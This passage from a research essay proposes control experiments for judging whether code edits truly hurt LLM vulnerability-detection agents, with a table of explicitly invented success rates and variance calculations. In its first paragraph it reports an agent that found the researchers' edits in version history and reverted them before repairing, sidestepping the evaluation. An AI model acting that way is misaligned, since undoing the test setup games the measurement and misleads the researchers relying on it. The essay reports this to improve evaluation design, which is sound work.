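Running tests also didn't always keep the repair agents from making mistakes. In one case, Kimi K2.5 saw a unit test fail, blamed a text string that the researchers had split in two, and submitted a wrong repair. MiniMax M2.5 found the researchers' edits in a project's version history and undid them all before starting its own repair. An evaluation that leaves this history available may therefore measure whether an agent notices the edits instead of how well it repairs code that contains them.

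The newest related test is in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It used vulnerabilities disclosed after the models' release, and the paper does not report selecting them by earlier success. A general rewrite left Codex's recall unchanged at 62.5%, whereas edits found by a guided search lowered it to 30%. The unchanged recall fits the idea that selection or memory contributed to the drop on CyberGym, but the support is weak because the general rewrites passed only 79% of the projects' tests and the task and programming language differed from CyberGym's.

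### A control that separates the explanations

A better experiment would start with a random sample of projects and make an edited version of each. The researcher would run the agent once on the original version of half the projects and once on the edited version of the other half, keeping only the projects it solves. The researcher would then test the agent on both versions of each remaining project in new runs. A third group, with no filter, would consist of projects written after the model's training ended.

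The table gives invented success rates for each explanation on its own, with the original first and the edited version second:

| Explanation | Filtered by original | Filtered by edited version | New projects, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of lucky layouts | 68% / 50% | 50% / 68% | 50% / 50% |
| Memory of the original | 70% / 45% | 70% / 45% | 45% / 45% |
| Edits make code harder | 70% / 45% | 70% / 45% | 70% / 45% |

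The first row uses the earlier example, and the other two assume that all projects are equally difficult. If selection is the cause, the advantage moves to whichever version the researcher used as the filter. If memory is the cause, the original has the advantage regardless of the filter, but the advantage disappears on new code. If the edits really make code harder, models do worse on the edited versions in all three groups. Several causes may contribute, in which case the differences between the columns would help estimate how much each one matters.

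The experiment also needs a control for the effect of editing itself. The same model could change a similar number of lines in files unrelated to the vulnerability. If these edits lower success as much as the edits under study, the drop is not due to how the vulnerable code is arranged.

Finally, the researcher has to separate the effect of layout from random variation between runs. Mahmud and colleagues show how to do this efficiently for the average success rate. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance in the agent's success probability between variants of a project, and $\nu$ the average variance between runs on the same variant. With $R$ runs in total and $K$ runs per variant, the variance of the estimated average is

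$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

This is lowest when $K = 1$, so it's best to use a new variant for every run. However, measuring the effect of layout requires at least two runs on each variant, because with only one, an unlucky run looks the same as a difficult layout.

The researcher can then compare how often two runs both succeed on the same variant with how often they both succeed on different variants of the same project. In the earlier example, where the success probability is either 80% or 20%, both runs succeed in 34% of cases on the same variant but in only 25% on different ones. If layout had no effect, the two figures would be equal. Using two runs per variant makes the average somewhat less precise. With 20 runs on one project, its standard error would rise from about 11 to 13 percentage points.

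A confirmed effect of layout counts as a blind spot only if someone can describe the layouts on which the agent fails. One possibility, suggested by the Mongoose case, is that the agent misses vulnerabilities that involve related calls in separate files. To test this, a researcher could take new projects in which such calls are in the same file, move one call to another file in half of them, and move an equal amount of unrelated code in the rest. The agent has a blind spot if it misses far more vulnerabilities when the calls are separated, both in these projects and in ordinary projects that already have this layout.
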